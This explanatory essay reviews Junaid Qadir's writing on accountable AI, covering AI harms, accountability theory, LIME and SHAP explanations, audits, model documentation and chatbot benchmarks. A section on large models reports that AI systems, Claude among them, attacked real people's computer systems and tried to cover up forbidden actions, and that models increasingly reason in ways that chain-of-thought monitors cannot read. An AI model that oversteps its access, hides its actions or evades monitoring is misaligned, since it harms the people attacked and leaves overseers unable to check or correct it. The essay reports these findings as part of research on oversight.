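# Junaid Qadir's work on accountable, human-centered and trustworthy AI

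## The harms Qadir describes and his case for accountability

Junaid Qadir is a professor of computer engineering at Qatar University in Doha. He writes about AI ethics, human-centered AI, and the use of AI in education and healthcare. He has published more than 250 peer-reviewed articles and holds a doctorate from the University of New South Wales, according to the IEEE Education Society's profile *Junaid Qadir*. Before Doha he worked in Pakistan, first at the National University of Sciences and Technology and from December 2015 at the Information Technology University in Lahore. There he directed a research group called the IHSAN Lab, according to the university's page *Dr. Junaid Qadir*. He usually writes with co-authors, including computer scientists in Lahore and Doha, a scholar at a center for Islamic legislation and ethics, and Andrej Zwitter of the University of Groningen, who works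 on data in humanitarian crises.

Qadir states his position most fully in *Toward accountable human-centered AI* (Qadir, Islam and Al-Fuqaha, 2022), an article in the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*. It catalogs the harms of AI, explains why ethics guidelines have done so little about them, and discusses how AI's developers and users could become more accountable. It surveys five directions for improvement: explainable models, regulation and institutions, fuller disclosure about models and datasets, "hybrid intelligence" (people and AI dividing a task between them), and a more diverse field.

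Qadir and colleagues ran no experiment for this review article, and nearly all the remedies in it are other researchers' proposals. The diagnosis is more their own. They argue that accountable AI needs engineers, lawyers, philosophers and political thinkers to work together, and that the field's lack of diversity holds it back.

### What "accountable" and "human-centered" mean

The three authors never define accountability exactly, and they apply the word to technologies as well as to people. The study of public administration has a stricter definition, which they do not use but which is useful for judging their proposals. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask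 questions and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences, which can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens thinks that if consequences are not possible, the actor is only providing information.

He also insists that transparency is not enough, because an organization can publish everything even if no particular body has the job of examining it. In a separate article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call the official to account. Much writing on AI ethics uses the word in both senses without distinguishing them.

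A model cannot be accountable by this test, because the actor has to be a person or an organization that can give reasons and face consequences if those reasons are bad. "Accountable AI" can therefore only be shorthand for accountable makers, sellers and users. Bovens had ministers and European agencies in mind, but the relationship he describes could also apply to software firms, since it doesn't require the actor to be a public body.

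"Human-centered" has an even looser meaning. Qadir mostly uses it for AI that serves human welfare rather than profit. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who helped develop the field of human-computer interaction, emphasizes human control in his essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology. He wants people to keep control of the technology and responsibility for what it does. He would rather build a small dishwasher into an older person's dinner table than send a robot to clear the plates, because the person then keeps doing the job.

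A third meaning comes from *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Qadir and Al-Fuqaha wrote with four others. The survey divides the ethics of AI into two overlapping branches. The human-centered branch is about the morality of the people who build, sell, operate and use AI. The other branch, machine ethics, is about how a machine could behave ethically.

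One of these meanings can apply where another doesn't. For example, Shneiderman's table-clearing robot might well improve somebody's welfare while reducing their control. The survey's usage identifies only whose conduct is to be judged, so it is the closest of the three to Bovens's idea of an actor.

### The harms

Five harms head the 2022 list:

- **Opacity.** Many models are black boxes: people can see the outputs but cannot readily understand the reasons for them.
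- **Fragility under attack.** Somebody who wants a model to fail can often arrange it with a small change to the input. Ahmad and colleagues recount how researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab altered lane markings slightly in 2019 and sent a Tesla into the wrong lane, though the markings remained clear to a human eye.
- **Bias throughout the pipeline.** Unrepresentative training data is the familiar cause, but bias can enter at any stage of building a system. One Amazon face-analysis tool was 31.4% less accurate at classifying the gender of dark-skinned women than of light-skinned men, according to the same survey.
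- **Environmental cost.** Training and running large models takes a great deal of computing, and so of energy.
- **Surveillance capitalism.** This is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy that makes its money by collecting data about people's lives, often without their noticing.

Better engineering could reduce opacity, fragility, bias and energy use, but surveillance capitalism, the last of these harms, is a reason companies might not make these improvements. Qadir and colleagues say that some interests profit from AI as it is and want it to stay that way. If they are right, better tools alone will not be enough, and someone must be able to hold the companies accountable.

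Qadir and his co-authors also raise worries they develop less fully, including deepfakes, automated warfare and lost jobs. For some of these, they draw on the "ledger of harms" kept by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group. Several entries in that ledger, such as loneliness and weakened empathy, concern phones and social media as much as AI.

Much of the list of harms comes from an earlier article, *Caveat emptor* (Latif, Qayyum and colleagues, 2019), on which Qadir was the fourth of six authors. *Caveat emptor* warned against careless use of big data in "human development", meaning health, education, agriculture and disaster relief, mostly in poorer countries. It already covered opacity, vulnerability to attack and bias. The list, published three years later, reused the Latin title ("let the buyer beware") as its heading and added environmental harm and surveillance capitalism.

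The most striking examples in the earlier article concern national statistics. In November 2010, Ghana's statistics service revised its estimate of the country's gross domestic product upward by 60%, which moved Ghana from the low-income to the lower-middle-income group. A similar revision in April 2014 raised Nigeria's figure by almost 90% and, as a result, the total for all of sub-Saharan Africa by 20%. (The 2022 article describes the two cases together as a correction of "more than 60%".) These revisions corrected badly wrong numbers that governments and aid agencies had been using for planning.

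Neither revision involved AI, so the cases are evidence about input data. A model trained on such figures would have learned the error, and a larger dataset of the same kind would not have helped. Latif and colleagues add that governments have a motive to skew the numbers in their own favor, since their legitimacy depends partly on looking successful. As they put it, people cannot keep their own score. Qadir later makes much the same complaint about technology companies.

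Their privacy example is about data that looks anonymous. In a set of mobile-phone records that gave each person's location hourly, to the nearest antenna, four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of the people. An older estimate was that zip code, birth date and sex together would single out 87% of the US population. To put a name to a record that has been singled out, an attacker needs a second source, such as a few places where a known person has been. Such sources keep multiplying, so a dataset that is safe when it is released may not stay safe. This complicates accountability, because the harm can occur years after the decision that allowed it.

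### Whether engineers share the blame

Qadir has argued in two ways that tools are not neutral. This is his response to a defense that engineers could offer, that they are not accountable for harm because the tool was sound and people used it badly.

The 2019 argument is about big-data analysis, which is what mathematicians call an ill-posed problem. No single model is the right one for a given dataset, so the analyst has to add assumptions to get any result. Those assumptions come from the analyst's own knowledge, experience and beliefs. In the authors' view, programmers therefore carry a disproportionate share of the responsibility for what the algorithms do.

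In 2022, Qadir and colleagues extend the argument to technology in general by contrasting two philosophies. Technological instrumentalism holds that tools are neutral, so only people's behavior and circumstances matter. Technological determinism holds that a tool's features can push behavior in unexpected directions. They favor determinism because it makes engineers responsible for the outcomes of their products.

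Strict technological determinism would undermine the case for accountability. If a technology's properties fix what people do with it, and technologies develop regardless of anyone's intentions, then engineers have no more control than users. Nobody can fairly demand a justification from someone who had no choice. The argument needs a much weaker claim, that design choices influence behavior and designers could have chosen otherwise.

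The weaker claim is close to the view of the computer scientist Cal Newport. They take the contrast from his 2020 essay *When Technology Goes Awry*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. Newport finds instrumentalism ill-suited "on its own" to current problems and recommends a more determinist view only "in some circumstances". One of his cases is the email system that IBM introduced in the early 1980s. The company measured how many memos and calls its staff exchanged and bought a $10 million mainframe to carry the load. The machine overloaded almost at once, because email was so easy to send that people sent far more messages, to far more colleagues. Another case is Facebook's "like" button. Its engineers wanted to clear away short comments such as "nice!", but users began checking their accounts all day for signs of approval.

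The engineers didn't intend the result in either case, so it is hard to blame them for the initial effects. Newport makes a more practical proposal, that engineers treat such side effects as one more aspect of performance, to measure and correct as they would a slow server. On this view, their responsibility begins when the effect becomes visible and grows with every version that leaves it in place. That also seems the most defensible reading of Qadir's position, and he and his co-authors adopt the idea of side effects as a measure of performance.

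Two difficulties remain. First, instrumentalism, as Newport describes it, covers the motives of the people who develop a tool as well as those who use it, so it never excused the developers. Surveillance capitalism fits this view, since companies gather the data for profit. Second, Newport concedes that Facebook's engineers would have struggled to rein in the "like" button once its excesses were making money for the company. An engineer may share the responsibility and still lack the power to act on it, so the firm is often the better actor to hold to account in Bovens's sense.

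### Why the ethics guidelines have been "toothless"

By 2022, companies, governments and professional bodies had produced many ethical principles for AI. Qadir and colleagues call the field that grew up around them a bandwagon, and "toothless". They argue that the guidelines are too abstract for developers to apply, written by the companies they cover, and mostly not enforced by any authority.

The evidence for the first complaint is good. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents for *Artificial Intelligence*, a review on which the 2022 article relies, and 88% of them were released after 2016. They found that responsibility and accountability are "rarely defined". Some documents assign responsibility to developers, others to designers, institutions or the whole industry, and there is disagreement about whether an AI system might itself be accountable in the way a person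 is. This makes it hard to identify the actor in Bovens's scheme, and harder still to identify the forum. Shneiderman reaches a similar conclusion from an engineer's perspective. He accepts principles such as "mitigate social biases", but says software engineers also need specific guidance, clear examples and some way to tell when they have done a good job.

The remedies Qadir and colleagues mention include better teaching and checklists that developers help to write. Qadir had already tried to improve teaching himself. In 2018 he and Suleman published a conference paper on designing and running a course in ethics, Islamic values and technology, which set religious values beside secular ethical frameworks.

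The 2022 article's complaint that the guidelines "are themselves developed by the technology companies" is somewhat overstated. In the collection that Jobin and colleagues assembled, private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and private-sector alliances another four, about 27% in all. Government agencies and intergovernmental bodies issued 26. The companies' own codes can fairly be called self-policing, and suspicion of them is reasonable. Ahmad and colleagues observe that such codes usually serve to calm critics and improve a company's image. It may matter more that 24 of the documents address only the issuer's own members, employees or circle. In those cases the actor and the forum are nearly the same body, an arrangement that *Caveat emptor* questions in governments.

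Jobin and colleagues also found that no African or South American country was represented except through international organizations. Qadir does not cite this finding, but it is directly relevant to his worry that a narrow group is setting the direction of AI for everyone else.

In the 2022 article, Qadir and colleagues cite a review by Jobin and colleagues when they write that the guidelines appear to converge on justice and fairness, transparency, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and responsibility. This misreports the review, which lists privacy instead of autonomy.

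| Principle | Documents mentioning it (of 84) | In the 2022 article's five? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Yes |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Yes |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Yes |
| Responsibility | 60 | Yes |
| Privacy | 47 | No |
| Beneficence | 41 | No |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Yes |

This looks like a slip, since the smart-cities survey, which shares two authors with the 2022 article, gives the list correctly. Autonomy may have come from Floridi and Cowls (2019), *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, which the article cites in the next paragraph. Floridi and Cowls compared six prominent sets of principles and arrived at a different list of five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Leaving out privacy weakens Qadir's case, because it is the principle that surveillance capitalism most plainly violates, and more than half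 of the documents endorsed it.

Explicability, the new principle on that second list, matters more to what Qadir goes on to propose. For Floridi and Cowls, it covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Qadir and colleagues adopt the idea that explanation enables all the other principles. But an engineer could fully explain how a system works without establishing who is responsible for it.

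## Explaining AI decisions as a route to accountability

Qadir and colleagues call explanation a "crucial enabler" of the other ethical principles because it helps people explore why something happened, what else could happen, and what an AI system would do in a human's place. For example, a bank may refuse a loan for a good reason or an illegal one, and the refusal letter looks the same either way, so anyone judging whether the refusal was fair has to find out the reason.

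Explanations can also help establish who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a woman in Arizona. Ahmad and colleagues write that the car's software had detected her but treated her as it would a plastic bag or a tumbleweed in the wind. If so, the failure was in classification rather than sensing, which narrows down whose work to examine.

In *Caveat emptor*, Latif and colleagues had already connected interpretable AI with accountability. They posed three questions its developers would have to answer: how to ensure that the model is accountable, its output transparent, and its predictions fair. They left these questions open, and answering one may not help with the others. For example, a lender could publish a simple rule that charges women more, and the output would be transparent but unfair. The question about accountability makes sense only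 if it is about the lender or the software firm rather than the model.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way to get an explanation is to build an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow. For example, a credit score might add points for income, subtract points for each missed payment, and apply a cutoff. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, give a stricter test. A person should be able to work through the model, say what each part does, and follow the steps to the decision. A linear regression passes if it isn't needlessly complex. The alternative is to keep a black-box model and use a separate method to explain its output post hoc.

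The argument for keeping black-box models is that they are more accurate. Ahmad and colleagues report lower accuracy for transparent models, such as predictors built from fuzzy rules, than for black boxes such as convolutional neural networks. They say this is why researchers concentrate on post-hoc methods. But how much less accurate an interpretable model is must depend on the task. Nobody can write a short list of rules for recognizing a pedestrian in a photograph, but a loan decision may rest on a dozen numbers, and a simple model might handle those nearly as well as a black box.

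Qadir's position on this choice seems to have softened. In 2019 he and his co-authors suggested insisting on interpretable models for high-stakes decisions in areas such as healthcare and the courts. The 2022 article mentions new interpretable techniques only as something researchers could develop in addition to explaining black boxes. The earlier position is better for accountability, since an outsider can check an interpretable model directly but has to take a post-hoc explanation partly on trust.

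Even the 2019 article is not quite consistent. It defines interpretability as the ability to describe a system's internal processes in a way people understand, but one of its examples is LIME, a method that does not examine those processes.

### LIME, SHAP and a refused loan

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the work of Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. It explains one decision at a time:

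1. Take the case that needs explaining, such as one refused applicant.
2. Make many altered copies of it, with a little more income here or a different postcode there.
3. Run every copy through the black-box model and record the outputs.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the real applicant.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few variables, to the weighted results, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

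The result is an approximation that holds only near that applicant. Another applicant may get a different explanation, and so may the same applicant if the software makes different copies. The three researchers also proposed SP-LIME, which picks a small, varied set of cases to explain so that a person can get some idea of the whole model.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The team is the set of features, such as income and postcode, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for a given case and its average output. The method adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

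Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loan model uses income and postcode to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. Without either feature, it gives 0.30, the average for all applicants. It gives 0.50 with income only, 0.45 with postcode only, and 0.80 with both, so the bank refuses the loan.

| Order in which the features become known | Change due to income | Change due to postcode |
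|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.225 |

The two averages add up to 0.50, the gap between 0.30 and 0.80. SHAP values always add up to the full gap, which is one of the method's attractions because no part of the prediction is left unassigned.

The averaging hides an interaction between income and postcode. Income alone raises the estimate by 0.20 and postcode alone by 0.15, but when the model has both, the estimate rises by 0.50. The extra 0.15 arises because this applicant's income counts for more against someone with this postcode. SHAP splits that 0.15 equally between the two features, so the interaction doesn't show unless the analyst computes it separately. An investigator looking for discrimination might care about it more than anything else in the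 table.

The table also can't show whether the bank should use postcodes. Where members of one ethnic group live close together, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and the figure of 0.225 is the same whether or not the law allows that. Living in a particular postcode may not cause anyone to default either. The link might come from a factory closing nearby or from skews in the bank's old records. The applicant still doesn't know who put postcode into the model, who approved it, or who could take it out, and only someone at the bank or its supplier can answer that.

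Qadir and colleagues concede part of this. The limits they list for explanation in practice are the lack of causal inference, the risk of misleading correlations, and the time needed to calculate and display explanations. SHAP can be slow to calculate because twenty features form more than a million combinations. Software therefore usually has to estimate the averages from a sample.

The causal problem is harder, because more computing power won't solve it. Latif and colleagues wanted analysts working on development to look for causes rather than correlations. They quoted the statistician David Freedman, who thought finding causes required "the expenditure of shoe leather". In the loan example, someone would have to go and find out about the factory.

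### Doctors, trust and liability

*Explainable, trustworthy, and ethical machine learning for healthcare* (2022), a survey Qadir wrote with Khansa Rasheed and others, applies the argument to medicine. It covers explainable and interpretable techniques, and describes the black-box nature of some deep-learning models as a roadblock to clinical use. The survey says that clinicians and patients will need explanations to trust these models. It also points to growing questions about liability.

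Explanations bear on liability. Suppose a doctor follows a bad recommendation from an AI system and the patient sues. A court will want to know what the doctor could have noticed at the time, including any explanation on the screen. The explanation may not help the doctor. If it showed that the model had relied on something irrelevant, the developer's lawyers will point out that the doctor had a chance to catch the error. Lima and colleagues make the related point that users may absorb responsibility from designers because they are closer to the harmful decision.

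The survey describes limitations of the existing methods but also claims that explainable and trustworthy machine learning "can resolve all these ethical problems". That claim is too strong. For example, an explanation can raise people's trust in a model that doesn't deserve it. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people relied too heavily on algorithmic recommendations, partly because they trusted the accompanying explanations too much.

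Researchers often fail to check for this. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 meta-analysis, covered 62 studies. Only 18 reported involving clinicians in development or evaluation, 22.5% formally scored trust, and three explicitly evaluated whether the explanations were fair across demographic groups. A study that doesn't measure clinicians' trust can't show that explanations increase it, let alone that the trust is deserved.

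### What explanations do for security

Explanations can help defend AI models against attacks. Ahmad and colleagues describe how researchers used SHAP to build a kind of signature for the internal layers of a neural network. A tampered input tends to produce an abnormal signature, even when the input looks ordinary to a person, so defenders can detect it. But information about how a model works may also help attackers design more effective attacks.

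This gives companies a legitimate reason to withhold explanations, but they can also use it as an excuse. One compromise would be to vary the detail by audience. A refused applicant could get the main reasons, and a court or regulator could examine the rest in confidence.

### Whether explanations hide the people responsible

Lima and colleagues agree that responsible use of decision-making algorithms requires explanation, and they use Bovens's definition of accountability. But they argue that post-hoc explanations can draw blame away from developers.

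People may put some of the blame on the machine. They blame one another partly for the reasons behind their actions, so software that offers reasons can seem to deserve blame too. They may also blame the person whom the decision affects. Certain explanations tell people what would have changed the result, which suggests that they are in control when often they aren't. For example, someone refused a loan for lack of collateral may have no way of getting more.

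Developers decide which explanations people see, so they could exploit both mistakes. Lima and colleagues call this "agency laundering", which means using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect decision. They want developers to decide at the outset whether a system needs explanations, and to prefer interpretable models, which put more emphasis on the designers' role. They also want binding law, because they doubt that companies will take responsibility voluntarily.

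In 2022 this was a hypothesis, and the evidence for it came from studies of related questions. The best evidence on it came a year later, when three of the same four authors published *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three experiments with 1,153 participants in all. In one, 209 people read about a firm's AI system rejecting a job application from Taylor, a junior software developer. Some participants saw no explanation, some read that Taylor was rejected for lacking experience, and some read that she was rejected for being a woman. They then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the firm deserved on a seven-point scale.

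The ordinary explanation did not significantly change the blame on the developer, the firm or the machine. The sexist one increased the blame on the developer and the firm only. Another experiment, with 406 people, concerned a hospital whose system gives low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. The results were similar, with only a small effect on blame for the machine.

These findings count against the fear that explanation turns machines into scapegoats and, as the experimenters point out, against the hope that explanation leads people to the responsible humans. Blame rose when the explanation revealed a bad reason, and a developer who controls the explanations has a strong motive not to reveal one. The experiments didn't measure blame on the person whom the decision affects, so that part of the objection remains untested. The explanations were also single sentences about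 imaginary cases, much simpler than a SHAP table.

The objection therefore looks weak as a prediction about blaming machines, but it still seems right as a warning about who controls the explanation. Blame is also only a first step toward accountability, because it may help identify whom to question, but someone still needs the power to question them.

### Explaining large models since 2025

LIME and SHAP work best when a model takes a fixed list of inputs and outputs a single number. A large language model may take in thousands of words and then write a report or carry out a long series of actions, and a court would learn very little from a score for how much each word contributed.

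Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems ideal as an explanation because it is in plain language and comes before the decision. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended checking it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that such checks miss some misbehavior and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

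By late 2026, AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic found its model Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI saw a similar decline, with GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The legal scholar Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that monitorability should not be sacrificed for more capable systems.

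The alternative is to look inside the model. For years, the most ambitious researchers hoped to break a neural network down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce its behavior, which would have come close to making a black-box model interpretable. Two leading teams have now turned to more immediate problems. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described the Google DeepMind team's move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". A year later, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

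The Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's newer tools, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. It measures how small changes in a layer's activity would affect what comes later, averages this over many positions in the text, and uses the average to translate the activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the result as preliminary.

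Part of Lindsey's case for such work is close to Qadir's. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Lindsey argues that Anthropic needs to find the causes and explain them clearly to the public. The investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is far more than Qadir and colleagues could have asked an explanation to cover in 2022.

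As in the loan example, however, knowing what Claude represented internally during an attack does not establish who gave it access to the target or who approved the test. Anthropic is also investigating its own product with its own tools. To check the findings, an outside body would need access to the model's internal activity and to records of the staff's decisions.

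## Audits, documentation and representative data

Outsiders can check a company's account of its own product only if somebody kept records while building it. Qadir and colleagues bring together several methods that other researchers have proposed for producing such records. In some, the developer examines a system before release, and others provide a standard format for describing the model, the data or the computing.

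### What a developer would have to produce

The most demanding proposal comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They describe an algorithmic audit that a company carries out on itself while the product is still in development. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Their framework, SMACTR, takes its name from the initials of its stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
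2. **Mapping.** They find out who is involved in building the product, interview them, and draw up a map of these people and their roles.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the development team's documents and use a checklist to see what is missing.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, and chart the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's ethical principles, then write a plan for fixing the problems, a history of the design and a summary report.

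The second stage could settle a question that the loan example left open, which was who put postcode into the model.

Several of these documents come from older industries. The design history is modeled on a file that makers of medical devices keep. The auditors also borrow a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each failure. Raji and colleagues call the process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they think AI companies need to slow down when the stakes are high. An audit can end with a decision to abandon the product.

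The other proposals are for particular documents:

| Document | What the developer has to state |
|---|---|
| Model card | The model's intended use, its training and test data, its performance for different groups, and its limits |
| Datasheet | Why and how somebody collected a dataset, what it contains, and what it is suitable for |
| Computing budget | How much computation went into a reported result |
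| Checklist | What the team did about fairness and other ethical questions at each stage |

Margaret Mitchell, who led the work on model cards, and Timnit Gebru, who led the work on datasheets, also helped write the audit framework. An internal auditor collects the model cards and datasheets in the framework's third stage.

Computing budgets matter because a model's score can depend on how much tuning it received. Suppose that two models are equally good and that their scores vary by chance with the training settings. If a team tries 50 settings for its own model and five for a rival model, then reports the best score for each, its own model has a 50 in 55 chance, or about 91%, of scoring higher. Jesse Dodge and colleagues, whose work Qadir and colleagues cite, showed that accounting for budgets would have affected the results in recent papers. Outsiders could also use reported budgets as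 a starting point for estimating a model's energy use, which is one of the harms on Qadir's list.

Checklists are the weakest of these documents, because a busy engineer can tick every box without thinking. Qadir and colleagues favor checklists that practitioners help to design, and note that even these need support from an organization's leaders. To discourage box-ticking, the audit framework avoids yes-or-no questions and has engineers describe how they assessed a risk.

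Ahmad and colleagues add data auditing, meaning an assessment of whether a dataset suits a particular use and what could go wrong if the data is poor. The scheme they single out, from *Decentralized Big Data Auditing for Smart City Environments Leveraging Blockchain Technology* (Yu, Yang and Sinnott, 2019), seems to check only that nobody has corrupted or altered the stored data. Ghana's old GDP figure would have passed that check. They count the removal of third-party auditors as an advantage, since such auditors can be a security risk, but a human auditor could have asked how Ghana's statistics service arrived at the figure.

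### Whether companies can audit themselves

The 2022 article recommends internal audits, in which employees judge their company's product against the company's own principles. This recommendation is in tension with a concern the article also reports, that companies that police themselves may relax their standards when there is money to be made.

Raji and colleagues reasonably reply that external auditors tend to arrive after release, when a system may already have hurt people. These auditors can often see only the system's outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. Employees can examine all of these while there is still time to correct a fault, and the documents they write can help an external auditor later.

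This gives auditors access, but it doesn't give the company a reason to act on their findings. Internal auditors report mainly to their own colleagues, and if managers ignore a finding, the public may never hear of it. The paper proposing the framework acknowledges this danger in aviation, its main model. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a warning that safety work is never finished, and adds that standards can suffer when business interests take precedence. Makers of medical devices, the framework's other model, keep design records because US federal law requires them to.

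The two positions in the 2022 article are compatible if internal audits prepare a company for outside scrutiny. A company that audits itself becomes accountable in Bovens's sense only when someone else can demand the audit file and act on it.

In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues including Qadir (2026) examined AI moderators, which are models that screen text for harmful content. They report that the training data for two well-known moderators, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, is not public, and that this significantly hinders outside validation. Anyone can download both models, so a company can release a model without disclosing the data used to train it. Two models are too small a sample to show much about disclosure across the industry, but makers of safety products have more reason than most to invite checking.

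Published test results can also be incomplete, since an aggregate score can conceal a great deal. Hu observes in *Safety-Flag* that most evaluations of AI moderators still report aggregate accuracy on individual benchmarks.

### What an average can hide

Qadir and colleagues give the example of software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. If it fails on certain skin tones, the harm is life-threatening. With invented numbers, suppose that a developer tests a model on 1,000 cancers, 900 of them on lighter skin:

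| Skin | Cancers | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Darker | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 915 | 85 | 91.5% |

The model misses four in ten cancers in patients with darker skin, who have a tenth of all the cancers but nearly half of the missed ones. A hospital that sees only the bottom row will learn only that the model misses fewer than one cancer in ten overall. A model card that breaks the results down by group would show the difference.

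The average also gives the developer an incentive to focus on the patients it already serves well. Raising the detection rate on lighter skin from 95% to 97% would find 18 more cancers, while raising it on darker skin from 60% to 75% would find only 15 more.

Breaking down the results by group works only if the test includes enough people from each one. With 60 of 100 cancers found, the true detection rate for darker skin probably lies between 50% and 70%. If the test had included only ten such cancers, with six found, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to more than 80%, and the card would be nearly useless for those patients.

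This is one reason to count diversity as part of accountability, though Qadir and his co-authors don't spell out the connection. Patients missing from the data will find it hard to show that a model fails them, and without that evidence they can hardly demand an explanation. The article's other reason is that AI reflects the values of the people who make it, so marginalized groups need opportunities to influence how it develops. In Bovens's scheme, that would give them a place in the forum.

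The article describes two kinds of bias in data. Historical bias comes from real inequalities, such as the lack of women among past presidents of many countries. Representational bias arises when barriers in society keep a group out of the digital record altogether. Collecting more data of the same kind would not fix either problem. Following other researchers, the article suggests that AI developers learn from archivists and librarians, who have long dealt with consent, inclusivity and power when deciding what to collect.

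### Diverse data and inclusive data

Qadir and colleagues distinguish diverse data, which includes many groups, from inclusive data, in which people also recognize themselves in how they are represented. For example, a set of pictures of construction workers is diverse but not inclusive if it shows men working on a modern building site and women as toys or clip art.

The distinction and the example come from Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, which the article cites a paragraph earlier. Mitchell's team defined a family of scores for each idea. A diversity score depends on how close each group's presence is to a target. An inclusion score ranges from −1 for a picture that a given user would find stereotypical, to 0 for one in which she finds little or nothing of herself, to 1 for one that represents her well.

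Suppose a search for construction workers returns ten pictures. Five show men, four show women as toys or clip art, and one shows a woman laying bricks. Half of the pictures show women, which would meet a target of 40%. For a woman using the search, the pictures of men might score 0, the toys and clip art −1 each, and the bricklayer 1, for an average of −0.3. Taking the highest score instead would give 1. Mitchell and colleagues allow either method, so someone has to choose one and justify it.

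The distinction also matters outside image search. A medical dataset could contain thousands of photographs of darker skin but hardly any that show melanoma. It would look diverse in a count of skin tones, but a model trained on it would still miss melanomas on darker skin.

### Testing chatbots on Islamic writing

Qadir's later work includes a test for a community that general benchmarks mostly neglect. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025; Qadir is the last of eight authors) asked whether chatbots can write accurately about Islam. They took 50 titles from blogs by Islamic scholars, covering law, theology, spiritual conduct and the study of the Qur'an and of hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did). They asked three systems to write an essay on each title: OpenAI's GPT-4o; Ansari AI, which runs on general-purpose models but looks things up in the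 Qur'an and hadith; and Fanar, a much smaller model from Qatar.

Two AI judges assessed the 150 essays. The first was OpenAI's o3, with tools to search the web and retrieve Qur'anic verses. It scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six criteria and logged whether it could confirm each reference. The second compared the three essays on each title and picked the best and worst on several dimensions.

| | GPT-4o | Ansari AI | Fanar |
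|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (of 5) | 3.90 | 3.79 | 3.04 |
| Islamic accuracy (of 5) | 3.93 | 3.68 | 2.76 |
| Citations (of 5) | 3.38 | 3.32 | 1.82 |
| "Best" verdicts, side by side (of 200) | 84 | 116 | 0 |

Mushtaq and colleagues hoped that the two methods would support each other, but on Islamic accuracy, the criterion that matters most for religious guidance, the judges agreed only in putting Fanar last. The first judge scored GPT-4o higher than Ansari AI in all five subject areas, while the second preferred Ansari AI on 42 of the 50 titles.

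One OpenAI model also graded another's essays. The researchers say that hiding which system wrote each essay reduces the risk of favoritism, and they plan to use judges from several companies. A single human evaluator reviewed the judges' output and changed nothing. For future work, the researchers propose panels of three to five scholars from different schools of law, and tests in Arabic, which would be fairer to Fanar. All three systems are now old, so the study's method is more useful today than its ranking.

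### GuardEval and its headline figure

*GuardEval*, a larger project on which Qadir is the sixth of eight authors, combines 13 existing datasets into one collection of about 166,000 prompts and 64,000 responses, with labels for 106 kinds of content, including hate speech, sexism and requests for illegal help. The team used it to train a moderator called GGuard, based on Google's Gemma 3, and tested GGuard and competing models on about 6,700 held-out examples.

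The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) with recall *R* (the share of unsafe items that the model flags) as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe text.

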